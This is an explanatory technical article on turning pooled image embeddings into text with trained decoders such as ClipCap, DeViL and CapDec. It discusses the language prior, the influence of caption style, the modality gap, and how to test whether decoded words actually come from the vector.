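# Decoding image embeddings into text, and testing whether the text is faithful

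## What is a pooled image embedding, and what would it mean to read one?

A pooled image embedding is a single list of numbers, a vector, that represents a whole picture. A neural network called a vision encoder produces the vector, which is typically 500 to 5,000 numbers long. Other software then uses it in place of the picture, for example to search for similar photos or to assign the image a category. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so a person can't learn anything about the image by looking at them. To read an embedding, researchers feed it to a language model, which writes a sentence such as "a dog asleep on a sofa". That sentence may be based on what the vector contains or only on what photographs usually show, and it is hard to tell which.

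### From patches to one vector

Most current encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. A 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each holding 588 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the encoder adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position.

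The patch vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others, through self-attention, and then passes through a small network on its own. The last layer outputs one vector per patch, called a patch token, which can carry information from far outside its own patch. For example, the token for a square of brown fur may reflect that the fur belongs to a dog and that the dog is indoors.

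In the largest of the original models, each token has 1,280 numbers, so the 256 patch tokens hold 327,680 numbers, over twice as many as the raw image. Pooling cuts this to 1,280.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pooled with a summary token, usually known as the class token. It is an extra vector, identical for every image at the start, that joins the patches and exchanges information with them in every layer; its final state becomes the image's vector. Averaging is simpler: add the final patch tokens and divide by $N$. Every patch then counts equally, and an object that fills two patches of 256 directly supplies less than 1% of the result. Attention pooling computes the weights instead,

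$$p = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ comes from patch token $i$, and the weights $a_i$ add up to 1 and depend on how well each token matches a query vector. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, pool this way.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compared the three and found that they perform about equally well. It dropped the class token to save memory, because the hardware pads the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so 257 tokens take as much memory as 384. But vectors that work equally well for recognition may still differ a good deal in the detail needed to describe an image in a sentence.

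Vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, offer other places to take a vector from. They process input from left to right, so the vector at the last position can draw on everything before it. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven embedding models, of which Qwen3-VL-Embedding and VLM2Vec use this last token, while UME-R1 and Embed-RL use a token reserved for the purpose. Another option is to average the vectors at the image's positions in a hidden layer. The online demonstration *A 0.6B model decodes a 31B model's hidden state* does this at layer 47 of the 60 in gemma-4-31B, before that model has generated a word, and obtains a vector of 5,376 numbers. By that layer, a network trained on language has already processed the image, so a readable vector from there is weaker evidence about vision alone than one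 from an encoder trained without text.

### Labels, images alone, or images with text

What a pooled embedding contains depends heavily on how its encoder was trained, and the main training methods differ in whether they use language. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on up to 303 million labelled images in 18,000 classes. The network receives each label as a category number, so training doesn't tie the vector to a word such as "beagle". Training also doesn't directly reward detail that doesn't help distinguish one class from another.

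Meta's DINO family of encoders learns from images without labels or captions. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes training with two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Training takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image, with each large crop covering at least 32% of the image by default. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all ten. The student is trained to make its class token for one crop match the teacher's class token for another. This favours information that a close-up of a dog's ear shares with a view of the whole dog. DINOv2 also hides some patches from the student and trains it to reproduce the teacher's tokens for those patches. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this method up to 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of about 1.7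 billion images.

CLIP is the best-known encoder trained on image-text pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it as two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the similarity between every image and its own text, and lowers it for the more than one billion mismatched combinations. A final linear map in each encoder projects the pooled vector into a shared space, where an image and a sentence that fits it should lie close together. SigLIP makes a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and text match, instead of comparing each combination with others in the batch as CLIP does.

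Some models combine these categories. SigLIP 2 adds DINO-style losses for the last fifth of its training. Conversely, *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) freezes a DINOv2 encoder and trains a text encoder to match it, using the class token concatenated with the average of the patch tokens as the image's vector. Most of the adaptation happens on the text side, and the frozen encoder is still one trained without language.

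The difference shows up in captions. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected several encoders to frozen language models, trained only the connecting network, and had another model grade the captions from 1 to 10. CLIP and SigLIP averaged 6.8 and DINOv2 averaged 4.4, a gap they attributed to DINOv2's lack of language supervision. The language models received all the patch tokens, so the gap did not arise in pooling. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) built *DeVil*, a system that turns vision features into text, and used the same language model with two ResNet-50 encoders. The encoder trained on class labels scored 65.7 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and CLIP's scored 78.4. Neither comparison isolates the effect of language supervision, because CLIP also trained on far more images than the labelled set contains. A lower score could mean that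 the vector holds less information, or that it holds as much in a form that is harder to turn into words.

### Cosine similarity and the shared direction

Embeddings are usually compared by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

For $a = (3,4)$ and $b = (4,3)$, the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

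A high cosine similarity can be misleading when all the embeddings share a large component. Suppose four images have the embeddings (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0). The first two have a similarity of 0.98, but mostly because every first coordinate is near 10, which does little to distinguish the images. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), turns the first two into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The similarity between the first and third drops from 0.995 to 0. After subtraction, the cosine measures whether two images differ from the average in the same way, which is usually what we want to know.

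Real embeddings show the same pattern, though less strongly. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average similarity of around 0.3 between CLIP embeddings of different photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, and zero after subtracting the mean. (CLIP's text vectors share a different direction from its image vectors, which matters for decoders trained without captions.) The effect also appears in DINOv2, which is trained only on images. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.298 between the centres of clusters of DINOv2 vectors, and −0.001 after subtracting the mean.

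The average similarity between embeddings determines how large their common part is. If all embeddings are scaled to length 1 and $m$ is their mean, the average similarity between one embedding $x$ and the whole set is $x \cdot m$, because averaging dot products with $x$ is the same as taking the dot product of $x$ with the average. Averaging this over all $x$ gives $\|m\|^2$. An average similarity of 0.3 therefore implies a common part of length $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, more than half the length of each embedding.

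Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, checked the first step on COCO and found a correlation of 0.9998 between an item's average similarity to the rest and its similarity to the mean. They also found that a few coordinates cause most of the shift, and that common subjects lie closer to the mean than rare ones. So the mean probably carries some information, perhaps about what ordinary photographs have in common.

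Decoders are sensitive to how their input vectors are prepared. Lancaster (2026) subtracts the training set's mean from each vector before decoding it with *SRT Verbalizer v1*, a small decoder for the hidden states of large vision-language models. Lancaster warns that skipping this step makes the output worse without producing an error.

### How a vector gets into a language model

A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model first replaces each token in the text with a vector from a lookup table. All later steps use vectors, so one can skip the table and insert a vector directly. This inserted vector, called a soft token, takes the place of a word but need not match any entry in the table. Li and colleagues put a single soft token at the start of the user's message, while Lancaster's decoder turns one image vector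 into 16 soft tokens. In both, a small trained network called an adapter converts the embedding into the size and form that the language model accepts.

Soft tokens are hard to interpret by looking up the nearest word. Krojer and colleagues tried this on image patches in 15 vision-language models, and the nearest word was a sensible description for only 32% of the patches. The figure rose to 68% when they compared the same vectors with those of words in full sentences, taken from various layers of the language model. The language model can evidently work with inputs that don't correspond to any particular word, which is why researchers let it write a sentence instead of looking words up.

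The idea is older than today's language models. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) started with a convolutional network, the standard image network of the time, that had been trained to classify images. It mapped the network's last hidden layer into the same space as the word vectors used for captions. A recurrent network received the result once, before the first word, and then wrote the caption. Feeding the image in again at every word gave worse results, because the recurrent network overfitted to noise in the image. On one dataset the system scored 59 on a measure of word overlap with human descriptions, compared with 25 for the previous best system and about 69 for people.

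They trained it to maximize the probability of the correct caption $S$ given the image $I$, one word at a time:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_t \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1}).$$

Each word a decoder writes depends on both the image and the words before it. After "a man riding a", a network trained on enough captions will do fairly well by guessing "horse" or "wave" without any image. A decoder's language prior is what it would write from its training alone. This prior helps a captioning product, since a lucky guess is still a correct caption, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what the vector holds, because a correct word may not have come from the vector.

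Dani and colleagues later took up that second use, decoding different layers of a vision model to find out what each had encoded. They kept both the vision model and the language model frozen and trained only a translator between them. For one region of a photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 gave "pizza on a wooden table" and an earlier layer gave "a plate of food at the table". Dani and colleagues take this as a sign that fine distinctions form late in the network.

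### Present, recoverable, used

A decoded phrase can support three different claims, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and a decoder given the image's vector writes "cushions". *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) reports a similar case, where an earlier method that relies on features of the whole image produced "cushions" as the explanation for a cat prediction.

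The content is *present* if the vectors of images with cushions differ systematically from those of otherwise similar images without cushions. This depends on the encoder and the images, so it can be true even if no one has built a decoder.

Information about cushions is *recoverable* by a given decoder if that decoder, after its particular training, mentions cushions when the vector comes from an image that has them and not otherwise. Li and colleagues similarly define what they measure as the content that a fixed decoder can get out of an embedding. Their decoder is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with one recipe. Reliable recovery proves that the information is in the embedding, provided the language prior cannot account for it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a larger decoder or more training might succeed.

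The content is *used* if the vision model's result depends on it. The cushion information would be used if removing it from the vector changed the "cat" prediction. In the reported example, the cushions were prominent in the photograph but irrelevant to the decision.

The clearest measurements of this last gap come from text. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how the language model Mistral-7B represents demographic groups when it predicts their survey answers. A linear readout of one small component came 21–31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved those answers by less than 2% of their error, so the model contained information that barely affected its output. The argument does not depend on the input being text, but how often the same thing happens in vision models is an empirical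 question.

An encoder such as DINOv2 outputs a vector and makes no decision. To ask whether a piece of content in the vector is "used", we also have to say which classifier, search system or other task takes the vector as input.

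## How is a language model trained to describe a single vector?

The usual method connects a trained vision encoder to a trained language model through an adapter, which is trained on captioned images. Researchers freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged during training, because the aim is to describe the vectors it already produces. Krojer and colleagues point out that an adapter as simple as one linear map can be enough to make a frozen language model describe images.

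### One training step

For a photograph captioned "a dog asleep on a sofa", the encoder turns the photograph into a vector $x$, and the adapter $F$ turns $x$ into $k$ soft tokens, each with as many dimensions as one of the language model's word vectors. The vectors for the caption's words follow the soft tokens in the sequence. At each position, the language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the caption's next token, as in *Show and Tell*.

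Over $N$ pairs of images and captions, training minimizes the next-word cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell_i} \log p_\theta\!\left(c^i_j \mid p^i_1,\ldots,p^i_k,\; c^i_1,\ldots,c^i_{j-1}\right).$$

Here $c^i_j$ is token $j$ of caption $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of that caption, $p^i_1,\ldots,p^i_k = F(x^i)$ are the soft tokens for image $i$, and $\theta$ is the set of trainable weights. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The soft tokens add nothing to the loss because their positions have no correct word.

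The language model can also stay frozen. Backpropagation through it computes how each soft token should change to make the caption more probable, and training updates the adapter accordingly.

During training, the model predicts each word of a human caption from the words before it. When it later describes a new vector, it continues from its own words instead, so an early guess affects everything after it. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) call one consequence "LM runoff" in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. A model that has correctly written "the beach" may add "building a sandcastle" because the two often occur together in text, and a reader will think the model detected a sandcastle.

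### ClipCap, with shapes

Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, applied this method to CLIP's pooled embedding. Their released code, *Official implementation for the paper "ClipCap"* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), uses a CLIP vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. Its vector has 512 numbers, the default size in Hugging Face's CLIP software. The language model is GPT-2, with word vectors of 768 numbers. (The paper calls it GPT-2 large, but the parameter counts below only fit the smallest version.)

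In one variant the adapter is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with a single hidden layer. The shapes are:

- CLIP vector: 512 numbers.
- Adapter output: 7,680 numbers, cut into 10 soft tokens of 768 each.
- Input to GPT-2 for a caption of 9 tokens: 19 vectors of 768 numbers.
- Output used for the loss: 9 probability distributions over the vocabulary. The first comes from the position of the tenth soft token.

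A hidden layer of 3,840 units, half the width of the output, would give the adapter 512 × 3,840 + 3,840 × 7,680 ≈ 31.5 million weights, close to the 32 million that Mokady and colleagues report. They trained the adapter's weights together with GPT-2's 124 million, 156 million in all, and did not train CLIP. Training on COCO, with 120,000 images and five captions for each, took seven hours on one consumer graphics card.

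In the other variant GPT-2 is frozen too, and the adapter is a transformer with eight layers. It takes in the CLIP vector, expanded to 10 vectors, along with 10 learned vectors that are the same for every image. Mokady and colleagues also tried the two remaining combinations on COCO:

| Adapter | GPT-2 | Trained weights | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | frozen | 32 million | 92.4 |
| Transformer | frozen | 43 million | 113.1 |
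| MLP | fine-tuned | 156 million | 108.4 |
| Transformer | fine-tuned | 167 million | 109.8 |

With GPT-2 frozen, switching to a transformer adapter raised the CIDEr score by over 20 points, although the vectors, captions and language model stayed the same. The transformer either extracted more information from the vectors or was better at making GPT-2 write like the people who captioned COCO. The higher score doesn't show which, because any overlap with the human captions raises it.

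There is some evidence that the soft tokens both carry the image's content and prompt the model to write a caption. Mokady and colleagues looked up the nearest vocabulary word to each soft token. When they had fine-tuned GPT-2, the words included recognizable content, such as "motorcycle" for a picture of one. When they kept GPT-2 frozen, the words were unreadable, and many of the soft tokens were nearly the same for different images. A frozen GPT-2 hasn't been trained to write captions, so the adapter has to use part of its output to make it do so.

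### DeViL: from whole images to single locations

ClipCap describes whole images. DeViL (Dani et al., 2023) also trains on captions of whole images, but it can describe a single location at one layer of a vision model.

At layer $l$, the vision model holds a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ vectors, one for each location. Write $g_l(x)_{i,j}$ for the vector at row $i$ and column $j$. In training, DeViL averages the grid into a single vector

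$$\bar g_l = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_l(x)_{i,j},$$

where $S$ is the set of locations in use. A linear map brings the averages from different layers to a common length. They then enter a 12-layer transformer, the translation network, as a short sequence with one vector per layer, alongside 10 learned vectors. The network's outputs at those last 10 positions become the soft tokens for OPT-125M, a frozen language model with 125 million parameters. Only the adapter trains, with 88 million weights, on the loss given above.

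To describe one location after training, Dani and colleagues replace the average with that location's vector $g_l(x)_{i,j}$ and leave out all other layers. A network trained only on full averages from every layer would not have learned to handle this input, so they train it with two kinds of dropout, the random removal of inputs during training. One removes locations before the averaging, and the other removes whole layers. Both use a probability of one half and always leave at least one location or layer.

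Layer dropout was essential for describing a single layer. Given only the last layer of a CLIP vision transformer, DeViL scored 4.7 on CIDEr without dropout, 73.7 with layer dropout and 75.9 with both kinds of dropout. Given all layers, it scored 82.6 without dropout and 86.3 with both kinds.

Location dropout prepares DeViL less well for describing single locations. The last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 locations for a standard image. If dropout removes each location independently with probability 1/2, the chance that exactly one survives is $49/2^{49}$, or about one in 11 trillion. The typical training input is an average of about 25 locations. DeViL's descriptions of single locations therefore depend on the vector at one location being similar enough to such an average, and the caption scores don't test this.

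In another test, Dani and colleagues cut squares of several sizes from the centre of each image and used CLIP to find which square best matched DeViL's description of the central location. Descriptions from an early layer (layer 21) best matched squares of 64 × 64 pixels, while those from the last layer best matched the full image of 224 × 224. So the early descriptions are local, as intended. At the last layer, a description of one location largely describes the whole image, presumably because the vectors there already contain information from all parts of it.

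The main caption results come from Conceptual Captions, a set of three million images with captions from the web. DeViL scored 86.3 on CIDEr. Dani and colleagues compare this with the 71.8 of ClipCap with a frozen GPT-2, but ClipCap with a fine-tuned GPT-2 had already reached 87.3. Part of DeViL's lead over the frozen version came from its language model, OPT, since DeViL scored only 76.6 with GPT-2. LEMON, a much larger captioning system of the time, scored 104.4.

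Captions also changed with layer depth. For a CLIP ResNet-50, CIDEr rose from 34.6 at layer 21 to 54.1 at layer 39 and 71.2 at layer 49, and the number of different words in the captions rose from 3,374 to 5,228. Early layers produced more adjectives and later ones more verbs. This fits the common view that vision networks move from colours and textures to objects and actions, though early layers may also be harder to decode.

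Dani and colleagues also ran two tests that went beyond captions. First, they retrained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of over 50,000 human descriptions of what activates individual neurons. DeViL scored 33.7 on CIDEr, compared with 25.1 for ClipCap, but the two were level on a measure based on word meanings, at 0.382 and 0.381. Second, they used DeViL to map where in an image a given word is most probable, and compared these maps with those from Grad-CAM, an established method that uses gradients to find the regions behind a classifier's output. They deleted pixels in the order each map suggested, which should make the class probability fall quickly if the map is good. At the last layer, the average probability during deletion was 0.466 with DeViL's maps and 0.342 with Grad-CAM's, so DeViL was worse at finding the pixels that the classifier depended on.

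### What the adapter and the language model can add

Both the adapter and the language model can add guesses about what photographs usually show. Either could learn, for example, to mention a skier in the description of any snowy slope. The decoder's design affects how easily this happens.

A linear adapter is the least able to add details that aren't in the vector. Each number in its soft tokens is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, plus a constant that is the same for every image. It can't implement a rule such as "if there is snow and a slope, add a skier", which needs a nonlinear step. Merullo and colleagues chose a linear map for this reason and kept both the vision and language models frozen. They found that models with more trained weights were not consistently better. The language model is still nonlinear, though, so it can add a skier that isn't in the vector.

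Freezing the language model is a weaker safeguard than it appears when the adapter is nonlinear. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized a single soft token to make a frozen language model reproduce a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which the model can't predict from context, the limit was 792 tokens. Even Pythia-160M, which is about the size of ClipCap's GPT-2, reproduced 80 tokens of ordinary text, several times the length of a typical caption.

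This also means that using one soft token instead of ten doesn't tightly limit what an adapter can send. Kuratov and colleagues searched for a separate vector for each text, and an adapter trained on captions may fall far short of that capacity. But their result rules out the argument that the adapter was too narrow to carry a ready-made sentence and that the frozen language model must therefore have got its words from the image.

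More soft tokens can't add information about the image either, since they all come from the same vector, but they give the adapter more room to steer the language model. In ClipCap, longer sequences of soft tokens improved results on both training and test images when GPT-2 was frozen, but mostly led to overfitting when GPT-2 was fine-tuned. Longer sequences also require a much larger MLP. Producing 40 soft tokens would take over 450 million weights, because the hidden layer and the output both grow. Dani and colleagues saw no improvement beyond 10 soft tokens.

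Fine-tuning the language model makes it better at using an unfamiliar kind of input, but also lets it store the habits of the caption set in its weights, which strengthens the language prior. Li and colleagues test a decoder by having it answer questions about an image from the image's embedding. In an early trial, their decoder scored 57.0 when they trained the whole language model and 38.0 when they used LoRA, a method that trains only small additions to the weights. The amount of training data made an even larger difference. With the same number of training steps, going from 25,000 conversations about images to the full 738,000 raised the score from 30.7 to 57.0.

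The embeddings were identical throughout, so these gaps came from the decoder and its training. Restricting the decoder makes positive findings more convincing but negative findings less convincing. Even a restricted decoder can learn a good deal about typical photographs. *SRT Verbalizer v1*, for example, keeps its language model frozen but trains an adapter of about 44 million weights, which is enough to learn such patterns. Whatever the architecture, testing whether a particular word came from the vector requires an experiment that changes the vector and keeps everything else the same.

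### Captions decide what gets reported

Even a perfect decoder, trained on unlimited data, would only report the kinds of things that captions mention. Let $X$ be the vector and $C$ the caption. Without the vector, the lowest average loss per caption is the entropy $H(C)$, a measure of how unpredictable captions are. With the vector it is $H(C \mid X)$. The most that the vector can improve the loss is the difference,

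$$I(C;X) = H(C) - H(C \mid X),$$

known as the mutual information between captions and vectors. If a vector records how many windows a building has, and no caption's wording depends on the number of windows, that count contributes nothing to $I(C;X)$. Nothing in training then pushes the adapter to pass it on.

The output follows the style of the training captions. COCO captions plainly describe what is visible, and ClipCap trained on them writes sentences like "a man riding a motorcycle on a dirt road". Conceptual Captions came from the web, and its makers replaced specific names with general terms. Trained on that set, ClipCap described one photograph as "A politician receives a gift from politician." It described a picture of a bedroom with "The property is on the market for £ 1", which Mokady and colleagues attribute to property advertisements in the training data. Readers are unlikely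 to think that CLIP's vector contains a price, but "politician" is more likely to mislead them. It looks like evidence that the encoder recognizes a profession and not the individual, when the dataset's makers had removed the names from the captions.

DeViL used the same captions for training, which complicates its comparisons between layers. For a picture of an elephant, the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50 gave "an elephant in the wild" and layer 39 gave "biological species". "Biological species" is an odd way to describe an elephant, and is probably one of the general terms that the makers of Conceptual Captions substituted for names. Layer 39 may well be less specific than the last layer, but the wording alone doesn't establish how much less, or that the network finds an animal first and an elephant later.

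Reading the vector a second way can reveal when the captions are the cause of an omission. DeViL failed to name an American Staffordshire Terrier, although it had no trouble with "dog". Dani and colleagues then used CLIP as a classifier, comparing the image's vector with the text vectors for 1,000 category names, and the correct breed received a probability of 44%. The vector therefore contained information about the breed that the decoder left out, most likely because few captions name the breed. Mokady and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ClipCap left out a bicycle next to a train, and they attribute the omission to CLIP's failure to detect the bicycle. They report no such check, so the decoder could equally be the cause.

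### A code that must also rebuild the image

One response is to train the code on something other than captions first. *Vision-Language-Vision Auto-Encoder* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the code so that an image generator can rebuild each picture from it, then teaches a language model to describe the code. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it from the compressed form. The code here is a set of 77 vectors, so it can hold considerably more information than a pooled embedding.

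The generator is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally makes pictures from text. It belongs to the family of diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The 77 vectors go in where the word vectors of a text prompt would go. In each training step, Zhang and colleagues add random noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed version $y_0$ of the image, which gives $y_t$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise. The generator predicts the noise from $y_t$ and the code $z$, and training minimizes the squared error

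$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. The generator is frozen and only the encoder changes. When there is a lot of noise, little of the picture remains in $y_t$, so a good prediction requires the code to say what was there. This stage used 40 million images and no text.

Reconstructions were almost as good with fewer vectors. Zhang and colleagues measured them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. The FID was 5.30 with 77 vectors and 5.72 with 16. As with captions, some of this quality comes from the decoder, because a generator trained on millions of pictures can fill in a plausible sofa that the code barely specifies.

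In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen-2.5 to produce captions from the code, with the same cross-entropy loss as ClipCap. Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the training captions for six million of the images. The output therefore mentions the kinds of things that Gemini's captions mention, and these captions are much more detailed than COCO's. Zhang and colleagues also trained the encoder in this stage, which improved the captions. But they no longer applied the reconstruction loss, so there is no guarantee that the image can still be rebuilt from the final code.

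To grade the captions, they had a newer image generator draw each one and compared the drawings with the original photographs. At the best setting, FID (lower is better) was 6.64 with the encoder trained in the second stage and 7.55 with it frozen. Captions from OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 6.20 and COCO's human captions 9.90, which shows how much people leave out in one short sentence. But FID is seriously limited as a test of faithfulness because it compares whole sets of images, so shuffling the captions among the photographs would barely change the score.

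Ratings of individual captions partly fill that gap. Three people graded captions for 200 images on a scale from 0 to 6 for coverage, absence of invented content and correct layout. Zhang and colleagues' system averaged 5.17, and GPT-4o averaged 5.20. Their system does poorly on text inside images. They attribute this to the training images, few of which contained text after they had selected for visual appeal and screened out likely watermarks.

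## Can a vector be described without captions to train on?

ClipCap and DeViL learned from images that people had captioned. Other methods need no captions for the images whose vectors they describe. They translate a vector into a space that already contains text, search for a sentence whose vector matches it, or look up the closest entry in a store of text. Many of these methods still depend on captions, but less directly and less obviously, because they rely on CLIP, which learned from image-text pairs.

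### Translating into CLIP's space

DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no text encoder, so nobody can compare its vectors with sentences directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, use CLIP as an interpreter. They run the same images through both models and fit a map from one set of vectors to the other:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|W^\top f(x_i)+b-g(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

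Here $f(x_i)$ is the vector from the model under study and $g(x_i)$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The fit uses images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but no labels or captions. Moayeri and colleagues allow only a linear map plus a constant, because a more flexible map could change the meaning of its input.

A mapped vector can then be compared with CLIP's text vector for any phrase. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy in a test that involved sorting ImageNet photographs into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores. Most of the mapped models named colours better than CLIP itself, although they have about 25 million parameters and CLIP's image encoder has about 80 million. Most barely beat chance at reading digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that these models never learned what distinguishes one digit from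 another. The map could also be the cause, since it was trained on photographs in which digits seldom matter.

The map can also add content. The previous section noted that a linear adapter can't combine clues, but it can still pass on a single correlation. Suppose a model's vector records whether there is a snowy slope ($s = 1$ or $0$) but nothing about skiers, while CLIP's vector records both. If 80% of the slopes in the training images have a skier and no other image does, the best linear prediction of CLIP's skier coordinate is $0.8s$. The map then gives every slope a skier coordinate of 0.8, including slopes with no skier. The map can lose content too. If CLIP's vectors don't reflect some detail, fitting the map to them does nothing to preserve it, and the detail is lost before decoding.

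Moayeri and colleagues pass the mapped vector to ZeroCap, a search-based decoder for CLIP vectors. They tested this on three ImageNet classifiers. The last layer of a classifier stores one vector per category and scores an image by the dot product of the image's vector with each of them. ZeroCap wrote one word for each category vector, and paid raters compared the word with a collage of images from that category. They judged the word relevant for 95.1% of categories with a ResNet-50, 94.5% with a Swin transformer and 92.2% with a DINO vision transformer. Category vectors don't come from any single image, so the method evidently works on more than the vectors of individual images. But a relevant word may not identify the category, since "dog" would be relevant to every breed.

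### Training a decoder on text alone

CLIP's text encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and a text decoder can learn to turn that vector back into the sentence, using only text for training. Since CLIP gives an image and a matching sentence similar vectors, the decoder should also work on image vectors. *DeCap* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) and CapDec (Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson, *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP*, 2022) both start from this idea. Both use the same next-word loss as ClipCap, with a text vector in place of the image vector.

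A decoder trained only on text does poorly when it is given image vectors directly. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained one on three million captions from the web, without their images, and then gave it CLIP's image vectors for COCO. It scored 8.1 on CIDEr. When they corrected the image vectors first, the same decoder scored 42.1.

The correction is necessary because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. CLIP scales all its vectors to length 1, and for 5,000 captioned COCO images, the centres of the image and text vectors were 0.82 apart. An image is usually still more similar to its own caption than to other captions, which is enough for image search, but a decoder trained only on text vectors has never received vectors from the image region.

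Liang and colleagues trace the gap to how the networks behave before training. An untrained deep network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders are already separated when training starts.

Training doesn't have to bring them together. Given an image vector $x$ and the text vectors $y_1,\ldots,y_N$ in a batch, half of CLIP's loss depends on

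$$P_i = \frac{\exp(x\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x\cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

the probability it assigns to the correct text. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Add the same vector $c$ to every text vector, and the numerator and every term of the sum grow by the same factor, $\exp(x\cdot c/\tau)$, which cancels. The other half of the loss, which picks an image for each text, also stays the same if $c$ is at right angles to the differences between image vectors. So apart from the effect of rescaling vectors to length 1, the loss is indifferent to such an offset.

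The contrastive loss may help create the gap between image and text vectors. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on pictures of handwritten digits. The outputs overlapped at first but separated as soon as training began, at a temperature of 0.01, the value that CLIP reaches. Neither different data nor different starting weights can explain this separation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that contain less information than their images. The latter would matter most to a decoder, because shifting the vectors won't teach it words for things that captions never mention.

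### Noise and projection

One simple repair is to shift every image vector by the difference between the two centres. CapDec instead leaves the image vectors alone and adds random noise to the text vectors during training:

$$\min_C \sum_{T} \ell\big(C(\psi(T)+n),\,T\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon^2 I),$$

where $\psi(T)$ is CLIP's vector for the sentence $T$, $C$ is the decoder and $\ell$ is the next-word loss. The decoder learns to write the same sentence for a whole cloud of vectors around $\psi(T)$, in the hope that the matching image falls inside the cloud. Nukrai and colleagues chose $\epsilon^2 = 0.016$ by measuring how far apart five captions of the same image lie, using only 15 images.

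The cloud is large, although they describe it as a small ball. For a vector of 512 numbers, the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{512 \times 0.016} \approx 2.9$, nearly three times the length of the text vector. The decoder can still work because the noise is only about 0.13 in any one direction. It probably learns to ignore directions in which text vectors hardly vary, and much of the gap may lie in those directions.

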